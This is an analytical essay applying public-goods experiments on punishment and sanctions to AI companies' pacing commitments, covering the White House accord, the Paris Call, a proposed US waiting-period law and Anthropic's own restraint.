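In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Good Games* (2008), Nikos Nikiforakis let players punish those who had punished them. About a quarter of punishments provoked retaliation. Cooperators became less willing to punish, contributions collapsed, and groups earned less than those that could not punish at all. AI companies have many ways to retaliate, because they are often each other's customers as well as rivals. Google, for instance, competes with Anthropic but has also invested in it and supplies it with computing power.

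In 2008, Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared 10-round and 50-round games and found that punishment raised net earnings only in the 50-round games. Players in those games had time to establish the threat of punishment and then seldom needed to use it. On this evidence, punishment would help developers who expect many more years of rivalry, but not those who think the next two years will settle it.

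Timothy Cason and Lata Gangadharan raise a different doubt in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*. Peer punishment had worked in games with linear payoffs, where each extra token contributed does the same amount of good. Their own game had nonlinear payoffs, as most real commons do, and punishment added nothing whether or not players could talk. A likely reason is that players in a linear game can easily see that the right contribution is everything they have. When the best choice lies somewhere in the middle, they may disagree about who has done wrong. AI developers face this problem too, because only those who want a complete stop think the right speed of development is zero.

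Their result also conflicts with the token game, where fines helped groups that had talked. The token game is nonlinear too, so the shape of the payoffs can't fully explain the difference. It may depend on whether groups agreed on the fines and the limits in the same deal. Because of this conflict, the 90 percent figure shouldn't serve as a forecast for any other group with a list of penalties.

### What developers would need

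For chosen penalties to restrain AI developers, at least four things would have to be true:

1. The expected penalty costs a developer more than it gains from the breach.
2. Somebody has the legal power to impose it.
3. Breaches are visible enough for penalties to fall mostly on the guilty.
4. No capable developer can profit by staying outside.

Making a penalty large enough is harder than it sounds. If starting a training run early is worth $1 billion to a company, a $10 million fine won't stop it, even if the company is certain to be fined. The power to block the resulting model's release works better because it takes away most of the gain, however large.

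Without such powers, a developer's main way to punish a rival for racing is to race as well. That hurts the rival, but it also hurts the public and every company that kept its word. Ostrom's players faced the same problem when they could not fine anyone, because they could punish an overuser only by overusing the pool themselves. A fine let them punish one player without hurting the other six.

The industry has at least one weak penalty of this targeted kind, the loss of recruits. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and writes that those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. Losing a good researcher harms a company, and no court has to approve the penalty. But the penalty works only for practices that recruits can see and care about, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing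 the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates might praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in.

Larger penalties need somebody to collect them, and in a laboratory the computer does it. A private body that fined competing AI companies for developing too quickly would run into the same antitrust problems as an agreement to slow down. A company could avoid those problems by acting alone. For example, it could deposit $1 billion with a trustee, who would give the money to charity if an outside evaluator found that the company had broken its own published limit. That would make its promise more believable than publishing an essay would, but it would give rivals no reason to follow unless they cared about the promise.

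### The White House accord

The closest thing to a set of rules that the leading American companies have adopted together is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

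- Internal controls track a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including the risk that it hacks other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. That describes the arrangement quite well, whereas players in the token game policed each other. Under the accord, Google's auditor reports to Google's board, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gains any power over Google or even a right to see the report. This resembles a commons game in which eight players each promise to supervise their own withdrawals, with no system of fines.

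The accord also doesn't limit how quickly companies develop models, so a company could follow all four layers carefully and still build its next model as fast as it can. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, adds that the companies had already put several of the practices in place. They gave up nothing by agreeing to those practices, so to that extent signing wasn't restraint.

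The agreement could still lead to something stronger. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and a standard would give them a shared idea of what counts as a breach. Routine outside audits would also make later rules easier to enforce. A company that publicly promises audits and then skips them might face claims that it misled customers or investors, which is a penalty of sorts.

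Judging by Amodei, who called the accord only "a start", the signatories think more remains to be done than Trump's circle does. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility. If Sacks's view prevails, the companies could end up like the students who settled for moderate cooperation and never worked out their penalties. The accord does leave room for turning the measures into law eventually.

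### The Paris Call

In Paris on 9 November 2026, a different group of companies signed a declaration with several governments. Its text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments and nine companies. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reports a Canadian announcement that listed six governments and ten companies. The declaration is open to new signatories, which explains the extra governments on the Dutch list, but not why the Japanese company Sakana AI is missing from it.

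| Company | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes |
| Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba | No | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both documents. Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, and no Chinese developer signed either document, although the best open model from Moonshot, a Chinese developer, is only about three months behind the leading closed models.

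The Paris Call does more than the accord to make conduct visible to others. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and they recognized the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents, including between AI companies. Governments promised whistleblowers a confidential channel. Developers also committed to having a way to shut down their models, even during training. A company needs this to pause safely, but having it doesn't oblige the company to use it.

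The declaration's wording is more cautious where a commitment might burden developers. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company could argue that its present practice is enough. The declaration sets no penalty for breaking it, and there is no body to decide whether anyone has. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

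The signatories of the Paris Call promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize. Any real penalty would therefore come from national law, and a company could face very different penalties in different countries. Governments might not create any penalties, so the Paris Call is a weak example of a sanction that the players choose for themselves.

### A waiting period in law

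In his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, Amodei asks for penalties that a government would impose. He proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a rule against training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

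Under the speed limit, a developer that has trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

This plan comes closer than the accord or the Paris Call to meeting all four conditions. The government could block commercial releases and internal training that posed an unacceptable risk, so the penalty would grow with the prize. An agency would have legal authority, embedded evaluators could look for breaches, and every frontier developer in the United States would have to take part. An earlier Anthropic framework covers enforcement in more detail. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for regular risk reports and independent evaluation, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*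 lists civil penalties for false statements, protection for whistleblowers and a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies can't choose a lenient one.

The weakest point is probably visibility, since outsiders can barely observe how a company uses its models internally. Evaluators would have to tell capability research from safety research, and the two often overlap. A better method of training a model to follow instructions, for example, could count as either. The word "significantly" is also a problem, because a developer could improve its model in many small steps, perhaps none large enough to start the clock.

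Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even so, the delay would be much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September, unless the agency makes the wait much longer.

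Domestic regulation leaves out foreign developers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with it may be good anyway, though the group's main plan puts international coordination first. A domestic law at least removes American companies' easiest excuse, that another American company will take their customers.

No such law exists yet, and its supporters disagree about what it should contain. Lifland, for example, supports the waiting period but would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models at capability thresholds, which require difficult judgements about risk. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that nobody knows what pacing means in practice and warns that policymakers will choose a flawed version if nobody prepares a workable one.

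### What Anthropic does without a law

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a shorter version of the proposed rule, and its safety and security teams can use the new model during the wait. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Parekh reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders of its capability work, to security, alignment and safeguards.

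Moving these staff looks like real restraint, because they could have been making the next model better. But Amodei describes the steps as experiments, and Anthropic could end them with no penalty except embarrassment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström considers it optimistic to assume that six more generations of models would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability, and even then the waits would total only 84 days.

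Fourteen days is between a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and the race with other labs. We can't tell from the gap alone whether Anthropic prefers joint restraint but fears being the only one to hold back, or wants credit for supporting a strict law that it doesn't expect to pass.

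Its share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, after dipping below the offer price the week before. Other news may have moved it, so this is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't panic at the prospect of a 14-day wait. They might react differently to a 90-day wait if no rival faced one.

### Choosing a rule and asking for one

The players in Ostrom's experiments set their own fines, applied them and bore the cost. Companies that lobby for a law have less control, because legislators write it and an agency enforces it, perhaps more strictly than the companies expected.

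Government enforcement has advantages over leaving companies to punish each other. Punishing a rival is a kind of public good, since the company that does it bears the burden and everyone else benefits, so each company would prefer that another did it. A government can pay inspectors out of taxes. It is also harder to retaliate against than a competitor, although companies can sue it, fund its opponents or threaten to move. A legal rule also avoids most of the antitrust problem that arises when competitors agree to punish each other.

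The companies might lose the extra cooperation that came from having chosen the rule. In the 2010 voting experiment, this appeared only among people who had wanted the fine. If Anthropic asks for a waiting period and Meta opposes it, there is little reason to expect Meta to comply out of loyalty to the rule, so inspectors would have to rely on penalties alone to deter it. A law that most of the industry had openly supported might work better with the same penalties, particularly if each company took the others' support as a sign that they meant to comply.

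However, the evidence about imposed fines isn't a good argument against legislation. In the token game, the experimenters gave players the opportunity to fine each other, sometimes without talking. A government agency that publishes a rule, investigates a breach and hears the company's side has more in common with the practices that DeCaro and colleagues found in successful commons, where enforcers hear from the accused and begin with warnings.

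### Rules that keep rivals out

Companies that help write rules may write them to disadvantage competitors. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Amodei has acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of this because it calls for regulation.

The token game shows how easily such a rule could be mistaken for good management. When eight players share the best total of 36 tokens equally, each gains about 41 cents. If six of the players write a rule that admits only themselves, each of the six puts in 6 tokens and gains 54 cents, and the other two gain nothing. The total surplus is still 324 cents, so a researcher would score both groups at 100 percent. Likewise, if the danger from AI depends only on the total amount of risky development, shutting out newcomers could make everyone safer while enriching the companies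 that wrote the rule.

Fixed costs can keep newcomers out even when the rule applies equally to everyone. If embedded evaluation costs a company $200 million a year, as Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture implies, it would take less than half a percent of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate, but half the revenue of a challenger that took in $400 million. Amodei's exemption for companies behind the frontier protects the smallest ones, but a challenger would have to start paying just as it caught up and became a serious competitor.

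Other parts of the proposal are hard to explain as an attempt to exclude rivals. A waiting period on models that advance the frontier would mostly delay whichever company is ahead, which is often Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with the federal law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. An incumbent seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite. But a large company can cope with dozens of different state laws more easily than a small one. Amodei also wants tighter controls on exporting chips to China, which would openly hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. His stated reason is to stop authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

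Motives matter less if the rule is fair, and legislators can check whether it is fair without knowing anyone's motives. They could charge for evaluation in proportion to revenue, have the agency assign the evaluators, and set thresholds by what a model can do and how well its developer guards it. A newcomer whose model is as capable and well guarded as Anthropic's should then be able to release it on the same day Anthropic could.
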